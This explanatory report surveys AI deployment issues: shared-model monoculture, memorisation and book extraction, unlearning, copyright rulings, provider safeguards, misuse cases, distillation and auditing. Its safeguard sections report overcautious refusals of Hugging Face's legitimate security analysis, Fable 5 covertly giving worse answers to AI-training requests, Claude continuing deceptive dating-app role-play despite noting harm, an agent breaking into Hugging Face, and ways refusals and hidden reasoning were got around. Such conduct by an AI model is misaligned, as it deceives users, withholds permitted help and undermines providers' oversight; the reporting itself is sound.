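The river metaphor appeared in 90% of the responses about time that Schaeffer and colleagues obtained from the original study. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither team had a matching set of human answers for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some online but suspected that AI had written most of them.

### Arguments in defence of a shared model

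Hedden and Raghavan argue that monoculture is less harmful than its critics suppose. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one whether the firms use one algorithm or many, and sharing an algorithm changes only which ten. This argument is good for jobs but weaker where places are not limited. If three hospitals use the same model to read scans and it misses a patient's tumour, no other patient benefits, and a second opinion from another of the hospitals is worth much less.

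They also point out that human recruiters share biases, for example in favour of attractive people and against foreign accents. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues offer some evidence that human errors overlap less. They reanalysed an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies, and found that applicants were rejected everywhere as often as would be expected if the companies had decided independently. But the experimenters had made the applicants about equally appealing, which left employers little to agree on, and some of the companies may have used algorithms too.

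Another argument for a shared model is that bias is easier to find and remove when one algorithm produces all the decisions. A shared model can also combine several estimates. In Hedden and Raghavan's simulations, firms hired the best people when they all used the average of many independent estimates. They did slightly worse when each used its own estimate, and worst when they all shared a single one. Averaging the estimates of language models would help less, because their errors are correlated.

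Hedden and Raghavan are most persuaded by the objection that a shared system may stop learning. If the first few recruiters ignore a good candidate, a hiring platform may stop showing that person to anyone, so its mistake would go undetected. In their simulations, groups that learned separately identified the better of two options more often than one group that shared all its information.

Randomisation can restore some variety. If the three employers in the example keep their shared model but each sends a random quarter of its rejections to a human recruiter, the share of suitable applicants whom nobody considers falls from 20% to 20% × 0.75³, or 8.4%. However, the recruiters must also read many unsuitable applications.

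For generated text, users can vary the prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues tried changes such as telling models to act as a poet known for startling imagery. The most effective prompts reduced the most common idea's share of classifiable responses from 48% to about 35%. The number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise, and the researchers did not test the quality of the writing.

### How corrections spread

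A provider that hosts a model can correct it for every customer at once. Users who download the weights must install a new version themselves, and Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that nothing guarantees they will. This follows from how the two kinds of access work. The paper gives no figures for how quickly users update.

Suppose a developer removes a dialect bias from its model. Employers that use the hosted version get the fix when the provider switches them to the new model. An employer that downloaded and fine-tuned the old model must download the new weights, repeat its fine-tuning and test the result. Copies that nobody maintains will keep the bias.

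Central control also means that an update with a new fault reaches every customer. Employers with their own copy of the model can keep the old version while they test the new one. They can also correct a fault themselves, whereas customers of a closed model have to wait for the provider. For example, they could use the method Karvonen and Marks used to remove information about race from a model's activations.

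### Whether released weights increase variety

Releasing weights gives employers more models to choose from and lets them modify the one they choose, but having more models does not necessarily make decisions more varied. The ten models in Bone and colleagues' study all had open weights and came from different developers, yet they often rejected the same people. In the Hugging Face data, also from open models, every pair of models agreed on wrong answers more often than would be expected if they had chosen at random.

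Many downloadable models are adaptations of a few others. Tse and colleagues warn that when many products rely on a small number of open base models, flaws in those models can cause failures in all the products. If employers leave a closed provider and all download the same popular model, they gain more control over the model, but their decisions still depend on one set of weights.

Employers can get more variety by making substantial changes to the model they use. Bone and colleagues recommend that firms create their own training data for shaping a model's behaviour instead of relying on common public datasets. The 2022 experiments also suggest that fine-tuning all of a model's weights leads to fewer shared failures than adding a small classifier to an unchanged model. Most employers lack the money and staff to fine-tune a large model this way, so released weights may mostly move the concentration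 from a few providers to a few base models.

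## Personal data and copyrighted work inside trained models

A base model can also pass on pieces of its training data, such as a page of a novel or someone's email address. Storing such text in the weights is called memorisation, and getting the model to reproduce it is called extraction. Cooper (2026) stresses the difference between them in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*. Any text that is extracted must have been memorised, but a model may also have memorised text that nobody has managed to extract.

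### Why models store some texts

General patterns such as grammar make most text easier to predict, but they don't predict a phone number or the exact wording of a novel. A model can give these a high probability only if its weights store them in some form.

Models are much more likely to memorise text that is repeated in their training data. According to the survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), doubling the number of copies of a text more than doubles memorisation. Models trained on data with duplicates produced about ten times as much memorised text as models trained on de-duplicated data.

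Models also memorise some texts that appear only a few times in their training data. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, studied why this happens in Pythia, a family of models with public training data and saved versions from many stages of training. For each text, they used cosine similarity to compare the direction of the weight change that would make the text easier to predict with the direction of the change that training on it would cause. In the model with a billion weights, the similarity was 0.3 to 0.4 for memorised texts with more than five copies in the training data, about 0.25 for memorised texts with five or fewer, and about 0.18 for texts the model had not memorised.

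Training on other data tended to undo the memorisation of the heavily repeated texts, which stayed memorised only if the model trained on further copies. Such training had little effect on memorisation of the rare texts. The comparison used only 32 texts of each kind.

### How researchers measure extraction

The standard test for memorization prompts the model with the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from its training data and checks whether it produces the other 50 exactly. Fifty tokens is about 37 words, long enough that an exact match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. In most versions, the model always picks the most probable next token, so each prompt produces only one output.

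Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, showed that a test that always takes the model's first-choice token can miss memorised text. In one example, the first choice was right for 36 tokens, but the correct 37th token was the model's second choice, and the rest of the output went wrong. When the model picked tokens partly at random, as chatbots usually do, it had a 16.2% chance of reproducing the whole passage.

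If the chance of reproducing a passage is *p* per attempt, the chance that it appears at least once in *n* independent attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a model has a 1% chance of reproducing a passage on each independent attempt, the chance that it does so at least once is about 63% in 100 attempts (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) and 95% in 299. A single attempt would usually not reproduce the passage, making it look safe.

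Requiring an exact match also misses passages that a model reproduces almost word for word. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) reports that 1.42% of the Wikipedia passages tested could be extracted word for word from the open model OLMo 2 32B, and 2.57% when small differences were allowed.

### Books in open-weight and closed models

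Access to a model's weights lets researchers measure memorization without generating any text. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) used the weights of 14 models to compute the exact probability of each 50-token passage by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. It covered 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books, and counted a passage as extractable if its probability was at least 0.1%. This threshold is stricter than it sounds, because the model has to give the correct tokens an average probability of about 87%. In books published after the models' training, only copyright notices and popular quotations met it.

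Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books, but there were large exceptions. The table shows how much of two novels consisted of passages that each of three models had at least a 1% probability of reproducing. All three were trained on Books3.

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 0.3% |
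| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.3% |

Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3, but it had memorised almost all of *1984*. Given just the opening words of a *Harry Potter* book, it generated a nearly exact copy of all 304 pages.

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four closed models in August and September 2025. They could only send prompts and read the outputs, so they could not compute probabilities. They tried thirteen books and counted only nearly exact stretches of at least 100 words. These are their results for the same *Harry Potter* book:

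| Model | Share of book recovered | Longest stretch, in words | Did they have to get around refusals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | Yes |

Most of the experiments recovered 10% of a book or less, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reproduced nearly all of *1984* and two books that are out of copyright. The settings differed between models, so the results can't be used to rank them. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, but we can't tell from a refusal what the weights contain. Recovering the *Harry Potter* book from Claude cost about $120, far more than the price of a copy.

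Even when researchers have the weights, a low score doesn't prove that a text is absent. Llama 3.1 70B seemed to have memorised about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* when Cooper and colleagues gave it 50 tokens at a time, but nearly 80% when they gave it 800.

Some higher estimates are unreliable. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reported that fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. Cooper, who worked on both studies above, objects that this measure counted matches as short as five words and that the prompts contained detailed summaries of the passages. The researchers also did not test the method on books the models could not have seen, which would have shown how many matches arise without memorisation. Cooper accepts that fine-tuning can bring out memorised text and that the longest stretches, up to about 460 words, were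 genuine.

### Personal data and consent

People whose details are in a training dataset have rarely agreed to be included. Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, examined CommonPool, a public dataset of 12.8 billion captioned images from the web. They found credit card and passport numbers in it, and estimated that it included at least 136,000 images of résumés and at least 100 million images of real faces that its face-blurring tool had missed.

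People can ask for their data to be removed, but they first have to discover that it is there. Website owners can ask for their sites not to be crawled, but these requests have no legal force, and CommonPool uses copies of the web from 2014 to 2022, before many owners began making them. When one person found their own medical records in a similar dataset, LAION-5B, and asked for the records to be removed, one of the dataset's makers replied that the website hosting the images was responsible.

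Models can reveal personal data they were trained on, though they don't necessarily do so. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) recounts that researchers extracted names, phone numbers and email addresses from GPT-2 in 2021. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) reports that GPT-J-6B, an older open model, produced an average of 374 different email addresses from its training data when given 5,000 prompts that named nobody.

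Other reported leaks may be guesses, since a model given a person's name and employer can often work out the email address from the usual pattern. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, tested three older models in 32 languages. When given the text that came just before each item in the training data, the largest model correctly completed 1.08% of email addresses and 0.23% of phone numbers. Nearly all of these successes came when the prompt already contained most of the answer, such as a fax number that differed from the phone number by a digit or two. Without such clues, the success rate was close to zero. The risk to a randomly chosen person therefore seems low, at least with these models, but it is higher for people whose details appear on many pages.

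European privacy law can apply to a model as well as its training dataset. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024) concluded that regulators must decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, the board accepts that developers can rely on a "legitimate interest" instead of consent if they pass a three-step test.

Enforcement has been difficult. In December 2024, Italy's regulator fined OpenAI €15 million for training ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis, as ABC News reported in *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. According to PPC Land, the court ruled that Italy had no jurisdiction and did not decide whether the training was lawful.

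### Why deletion is difficult

A company can delete a customer's row from a database, but a model doesn't store each training text in a separate place. Training on one text slightly changes a great many weights, each of which is also shaped by many other texts. In *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) distinguish three tasks: deleting a record from the dataset, stopping a model from giving an answer, and removing the record's influence from the weights. Doing one of these doesn't achieve the others.

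The strictest standard for removing influence is that the new weights should be statistically indistinguishable from weights trained without the record. Retraining from scratch meets this standard, but it would be far too expensive to do for every request. Cheaper methods, known as unlearning, adjust the existing weights instead. A common one fine-tunes the model to minimise

−*a* × *L*(forget) + *b* × *L*(keep)

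where *L* is the prediction penalty from pretraining, and *a* and *b* set the balance between the two goals. The minus sign makes the text to be forgotten harder to predict, while the second term protects the model's other abilities.

Unlearning makes a model less likely to produce the targeted text, but the information may still be there. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, Pan and Wang (2026) could often recover supposedly forgotten knowledge over the course of a conversation. Stronger unlearning made this harder, but often by making the model's behaviour rigid rather than erasing the knowledge.

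A provider can also filter outputs, but a filter that blocked every exact copy failed when earlier researchers asked for the text in a slightly different style. According to a lawyer's summary, *The EDPB Releases an Opinion on AI Model Development and Deployment*, regulators can order a developer to delete a dataset or even a whole model.

### Illegal images in training data

LAION-5B is a list of links to about 5 billion captioned images, and developers used parts of it to train the image generators Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Imagen. In December 2023, its makers took it offline after the researcher David Thiel found links to child sexual abuse material in it. Hong and colleagues report that the makers released a new version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024 without the detected links.

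The new version doesn't change the models that developers had already trained or delete downloaded copies of the old list. Researchers have also got Stable Diffusion and Imagen to reproduce some ordinary training images almost exactly. Thiel could find the material because LAION-5B, unlike most training data, was public.

### Copyright rulings

In the United States, the main question is whether training counts as fair use, which allows some copying without the owner's permission. Two federal judges in California ruled on this in June 2025, and both sided with the developer on training. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that companies may train on books they bought legally, but not on pirated copies, according to JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026). In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria said training could be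 unlawful if it floods the market with competing works, but that the authors had not shown this. Ahmed and colleagues note that the authors did not show in either case that the models could reproduce substantial parts of their books.

Anthropic settled the claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion. The court gave final approval on 20 July 2026, according to Lieff Cabraser (2026), a firm that represented the authors. Broadband Breakfast's *Judge Approves a $1.5B Anthropic Settlement Over Books Used to Train Claude* (2026) reports that the payment comes to about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 works. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) says several people have appealed. The settlement leaves Alsup's ruling on training in place, but other courts don't have to follow it.

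On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had used summaries of court cases from Thomson Reuters' Westlaw service to build a competing legal search tool. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls it the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. The court distinguished the search tool from generative AI, so the ruling doesn't settle the question for chatbots. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court should not have treated the summaries as protected, because copyright doesn't cover the wording of an idea that can be expressed in only a few ways.

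A model that has memorised a book may itself be a copy of it. A German court decided in *GEMA v. OpenAI* that a model can be a copy, but the ruling was under appeal when Ahmed and colleagues wrote. Cooper and colleagues point out that this view would be especially risky for developers of open-weight models, because each download could count as distributing the book. They see no good policy reason to treat open-weight models more harshly than closed ones.

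### Data workers, energy and water

Training also depends on people who label data and rate a model's answers. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025), by the Communications Workers of America and TechEquity, surveyed 160 of these workers in the United States. Their median pay was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year, and a quarter relied on public assistance. A union helped run the survey, and the respondents may not be typical. In poorer countries, some workers must view violent and sexual material so that models can learn to recognise it. *Scroll. Click. Suffer.* (2025), by the labour rights group Equidem, describes anxiety, depression and post-traumatic stress among them.

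A single short request uses little energy or water, but data centres use a great deal in total. Google estimated in August 2025 that the median text prompt to its Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity and 0.26 millilitres of water. The water figure covers cooling but not the water used to generate the electricity. At that rate, a billion prompts a day would use about 0.09 terawatt-hours a year. Long agent tasks use much more electricity and water. According to the International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025), the world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of all electricity, and may use 945 by 2030. The report estimated their water use at about 560 billion litres a year, including water used to generate their power. AI accounts for only part of these totals, which cover all kinds of computing.

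## What a provider controls when it serves a model through an API

A provider that hosts a model can inspect every request, decide which customers get which abilities, and change or withdraw the model at any time. These controls sometimes block legitimate customers, and they can't stop people from using the model's answers to train another model.

### The path of a request

Suppose the software firm from the earlier example asks a hosted model to look for security flaws in the firm's code. The firm's program sends the request with an API key, a secret string that identifies the customer's account. The provider checks the account, and a filter examines the request. The model then receives the text along with a system prompt, a set of written instructions. The provider writes these instructions for a chat app, but API customers usually write their own. The model answers or refuses, another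 filter examines the answer, and the provider logs the exchange. Automated systems, and sometimes employees, later search the logs for misuse, and the provider may ban the account if they find any.

| Step | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Account and identity check | Banned customers, users in countries the provider doesn't serve | People with stolen keys, false identities or access through a reseller |
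| Input filter | Requests that look dangerous | A harmful project split into harmless-looking requests |
| Written instructions | Requests outside the product's purpose | Customers who write harmful instructions themselves |
| The model's trained refusals | Openly harmful requests | Requests with a false but plausible purpose |
| Output filter | Dangerous answers to innocent-looking questions | Answers that are dangerous only in the wrong hands |
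| Log and later review | Patterns across many days and accounts | Exchanges the provider didn't keep, and anything that happens elsewhere |
| Ban | Further use of a known account | The same person with a new account |

The filters are usually classifiers, smaller AI systems that sort text into allowed and blocked. A classifier can't tell the software firm from a thief who has stolen its code, because both would send the same request. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic therefore set Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers to block ambiguous requests as well as clearly harmful ones, plus a wide margin of requests that are probably harmless. The margin also helps against jailbreaks, prompts that get around safeguards, because a minor jailbreak may unlock only harmless material. When a classifier blocks a request, a less capable model answers it and the user gets a notice.

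False alarms are hard to avoid because harmful requests are rare. Suppose 100 requests in a million are harmful, and a classifier catches 99% of them but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. It will flag 99 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones. If a second classifier with the same error rates checks the flagged requests, and its mistakes are independent of the first's, about 98 harmful and 100 harmless requests will remain. Claude Opus 5 has two such stages. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a probe reads the model's activations during every request and passes anything it flags on for a further check.

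Customers can't always see what a provider does to their requests. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it had the model give worse answers to people who wanted help training leading language models, without telling them. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, critics objected that this could distort tests of the model, and the OLMo developer Lambert called such behaviour "categorically misaligned". Anthropic quickly switched to openly passing these requests to a weaker model.

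### What monitoring has caught

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic reported these cases itself and chose them for being notable, and no provider can count the misuse it fails to notice. The cases are therefore evidence of what monitoring can detect, but not of how often it succeeds.

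In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have made the chikungunya virus better at spreading and evading immunity. Such work can help develop vaccines, but it can also make a virus more dangerous, and the applicants planned to do it at a military institute. The blocked request led Anthropic to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. The platform's developer then arranged for biology questions to go to more permissive models if Claude would refuse them. Claude also helped edit later documents from the virus project, which described the changes to the virus as a loss of function instead of a gain.

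Some misuse cannot be detected from any single exchange. A Chinese studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played about three-quarters of the people, all of whom the studio advertised as human. In two weeks of April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 invented characters, who had talked to at least 25,000 people. The system prompt looked like one for ordinary role-play, and Claude stayed in character in almost every exchange that Anthropic sampled. In a few exchanges, Claude noted in its written reasoning that the deception was harming someone who was ill or distressed, but continued it.

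Account checks did not stop a French-speaking hacker who attacked European political parties and media for a month using only stolen API keys. The hacker's program searched public software packages for exposed keys and switched between them, mixing its requests with those of the keys' owners. The hacker broke into the internal systems of at least 14 of 42 targets before Anthropic disrupted the campaign.

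Monitoring caught a French advertising agency at an earlier stage. The agency had used Claude to fill about 70 fake news websites, and Anthropic removed its account before most of the 8,913 articles had attracted readers. A provider can catch such an operation while people are still preparing it, whereas a social media company usually sees only the published posts. But Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operation at a radio station in the Central African Republic only after a tip from the investigators at All Eyes on Wagner. Claude had refused that operator's request to name real people as militants, and the operator switched to stories with anonymous sources.

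Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos models in these cases, apart from one case of distillation. The safeguards may have worked, or the misuse may have gone unnoticed. In one case that supports the first explanation, a researcher working on bird flu viruses that spread among mammals used the older models Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which had weaker safeguards. Anthropic judged that these models gave mostly clerical help.

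### Adjusting safeguards and trusting some users more

Providers also adjust their safeguards after release. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. In August 2026, it rewrote the rules for what its classifier should block and retrained the classifier. As a result, about 85% fewer biology requests went to a weaker model, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Fable 5 could then explain lab results and symptoms more freely, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model.

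Better classifiers can't resolve every case, because the same knowledge can serve opposite purposes. Scientists developed the blood pressure drug captopril from a component of snake venom that makes blood pressure crash. Anthropic's threat report describes a researcher who used Claude to build a catalogue of venom toxins and a program for designing new ones. The stated aim was to find painkillers and other medicines, but the program could also have designed paralysing agents. The classifier let most of this work through, as Anthropic had intended, because it was meant to stop novices from making known biological weapons.

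Anthropic concluded that it could safely offer its models' strongest biological abilities only to users it had checked. Under this approach, called trusted access, the provider verifies a customer's identity and purpose, then relaxes some safeguards. Anthropic offers Mythos only this way. A separate programme verifies life scientists and gives them models with fewer restrictions on biology.

Trusted access makes the approved organisations attractive targets. According to Anthropic, a Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, hoping to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. The attempt failed, but the attacker had already stolen working API keys from an AI vendor.

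### The refusal to help Hugging Face

In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into the computers of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its security team wanted to use AI to help reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. The team first tried leading models through commercial APIs, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. Fortune (2026) reported that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused much of the work.

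The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and the passwords and other credentials in the log never left the company. Hugging Face advised other security teams to have a capable model ready on their own computers before an attack, but added that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. At the time, the company did not know that OpenAI's models had carried out the attack during an internal test. Outside researchers later investigated the incident.

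The hosted models may well have been able to analyse the log. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* argues that the real limit was what the provider could check, since it had no proof that the log came from Hugging Face's own systems or that the people asking were its security staff. OpenMined, a non-profit, proposes that customers send such proof with their requests, and is developing technology for this. Trusted access might also have solved the problem, but only if Hugging Face had arranged it before the attack.

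### The June 2026 suspension

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government barred foreign nationals from using them. The order applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed online.

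The government's letter cited national security but gave no details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic understood that the concern was a jailbreak of Fable 5. It later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

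Anthropic argued that this was too minor to justify withdrawing a model with so many users. In its tests, many weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted this done through a transparent legal process. It also warned that applying the same standard to other models would stop almost all new releases, since no provider can prevent every jailbreak.

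These arguments rest on Anthropic's own tests and its account of what officials told it. In its first statement, Anthropic described the technique as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It mentioned the exploit code only in its later account.

On 26 June, the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. Four days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to export Fable 5 or Mythos 5, as Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July, nineteen days after the order. The Commerce Department lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

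By then Anthropic had also trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often, so a customer like the software firm got back a slightly less useful model. Anthropic has since begun working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for jailbreaks. The draft scores a jailbreak on how far it takes users beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could use it in an attack, and how easily others could find it.

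### Training a rival model on the outputs

A provider that serves a model through an API can keep the weights private, but other developers can still use the model's outputs for distillation. They send the model many prompts, save the answers, and fine-tune their own model, called the student, to predict those answers token by token. The student can pick up many of the original model's abilities. Companies routinely distill their own models, but distilling another company's model against that company's terms of use is disputed.

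A model's reasoning is especially useful for training a student model, because the student can learn the steps as well as the answer. Claude therefore shows users only a summary of its reasoning, and the API returns a coded reference to the full version. Anthropic says that Alibaba got around this by adding an instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning in the answer. It also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek saved the coded references, opened new conversations and got Claude to turn them back into the full text.

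Anthropic attributed the following numbers of exchanges to five Chinese companies. The periods differ, so the figures don't give a fair ranking.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
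| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

Bans slowed these campaigns but did not stop them. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that Alibaba had been using, the company moved its requests to a second group. Stronger safeguards had some effect. Z.ai tried to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills, gave up, and turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, which its staff thought had weaker safeguards. Claude's safeguards don't carry over to a student model. In Anthropic's research, distillation could also help a student gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the saved exchanges contained little about either.

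On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese companies of distilling American models "at an industrial scale" since at least 2024. Bloomberg's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models* (2026) lists the six companies as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. CyberScoop reported that the agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. According to Chan's *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026), the agencies also said the Chinese government probably knew about it.

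China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded and credited the country's progress to its own technological strength. The commerce ministry defended distillation itself. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state newspaper *Global Times*, quoted a spokesperson who called it a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and accused Washington of a double standard. That defense doesn't address the charge that the companies used fake accounts and stolen keys. But Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders can't inspect the account records behind its figures.

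It is also unclear how much distillation contributes to the Chinese models. The agencies claim that it is central, but in April the White House official Michael Kratsios suggested that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up over time, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

### Logs and privacy

A provider can connect requests from different days and accounts only if it stores them. Anthropic gives this reason in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* for storing prompts and answers for 30 days, starting with Fable 5. It says it does not train models on business customers' data without permission. According to *Covered Models*, it deletes the records after at least 30 days unless a safety investigation or a legal duty requires it to keep them longer. Eligible customers can still use older Claude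 models without having their prompts and answers stored.

Many banks, law firms and health companies found the new rule hard to accept because other rules restrict who may see their data. In September 2026, Anthropic announced an arrangement that lets customers store the logs in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems scan the logs and send any warnings to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee reads the logs. The Stack reported that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier. Anthropic planned to roll out its version in phases from the autumn, and meanwhile let eligible customers use Fable without stored logs.

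This arrangement works well against someone who has stolen a customer's key, but less well when the customer is misusing the model, because the warnings go to the customer. The platform behind the chikungunya request had used a service that stored no records, in order to hide what its users were doing.

Logs can also expose people who don't know that a provider has their data. Anthropic says that Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days without telling them. Two of these customers sent sensitive data while thinking they were using Moonshot's own model, Kimi. One, whom Anthropic believed to be linked to the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance data about a single person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. The other, an engineer, revealed working passwords from several large Chinese companies.

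## What outsiders can find out by querying an API

Anyone with an account can test a closed model by sending it requests and studying the answers. Researchers call this a black-box audit, and the name-swap tests of hiring models are one example. With enough requests, an auditor can measure how often a model behaves in a given way and estimate the margin of error. The main difficulty is that the provider can change the model, withhold information about it or close the auditor's account.

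### The steps of an audit

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether an employer's screening model treats men and women alike. The auditor first turns this question into a claim that data could contradict, such as "the shortlisting rates for men and women differ by no more than 2 percentage points". Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, write a requirement like this as

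*g* = |gap| − *η*

where the gap is the demographic parity gap between the two groups and *η* is the largest gap allowed. The model complies if *g* is zero or less.

The auditor must also choose whether to presume that the model complies. If so, the model passes unless the data clearly show otherwise, which gives the employer a reason to supply as little data as possible. Under the opposite presumption, the employer has to supply enough data to show that the model complies. Cen and Alur's example is New York City's Local Law 144, which requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools. The city's rules call for enough data to make an audit "statistically significant" but don't specify which presumption applies. A significance test can reject a presumption but can't confirm it, so if auditors presume that tools are fair, more data won't produce a significant result for a tool that is fair.

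Next, the auditor chooses the inputs. Real job applications show how the tool works in practice, while invented ones let the auditor change one detail at a time. The prompt should include the employer's own instructions, because Karvonen and Marks found that realistic details could produce bias that a simple prompt didn't.

The auditor then sends each application several times, because most models choose their words partly at random. But repeats can't replace more applications. If ten answers about one application have a correlation of 0.5, they are worth only about 1.8 independent answers, using the formula for correlated forecasters, 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.5).

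A program can score yes-or-no answers by counting them. Human judges or another model must score free-text answers, and both make mistakes. The auditor also has to decide how to count refusals and how to count answers from a weaker model used after a filter blocked the request.

Finally, the auditor estimates the error. With *n* independent answers per group and rates of *p*₁ and *p*₂, the 95% margin of error for the gap is about

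1.96 × √{[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / *n*}

With rates of 55% and 50% and 1,560 answers per group, the margin of error for the gap is 3.5 points, so the true gap is probably between 1.5 and 8.5 points.

### How many queries an audit needs

Auditors usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power) and at most a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. The number of independent queries this takes per group is about

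*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 7.85 comes from the two error limits. Halving the difference makes the audit about four times as large, because the formula divides by its square.

| Rates to tell apart | Queries per group |
|---|---|
| 50% and 60% | about 385 |
| 50% and 55% | about 1,560 |
| 50% and 52% | about 9,800 |
| 50% and 51% | about 39,000 |

Rates near 50% are the hardest to tell apart. Distinguishing 1% from 2% takes only about 2,300 queries per group.

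Paired inputs, such as the two copies in a name-swap test, need far fewer, because differences between applicants cancel out. If *D* is the share of pairs in which the two copies get different answers, and *d* is the gap, the number of pairs needed is about

7.85 × (*D* − *d*²) / *d*²

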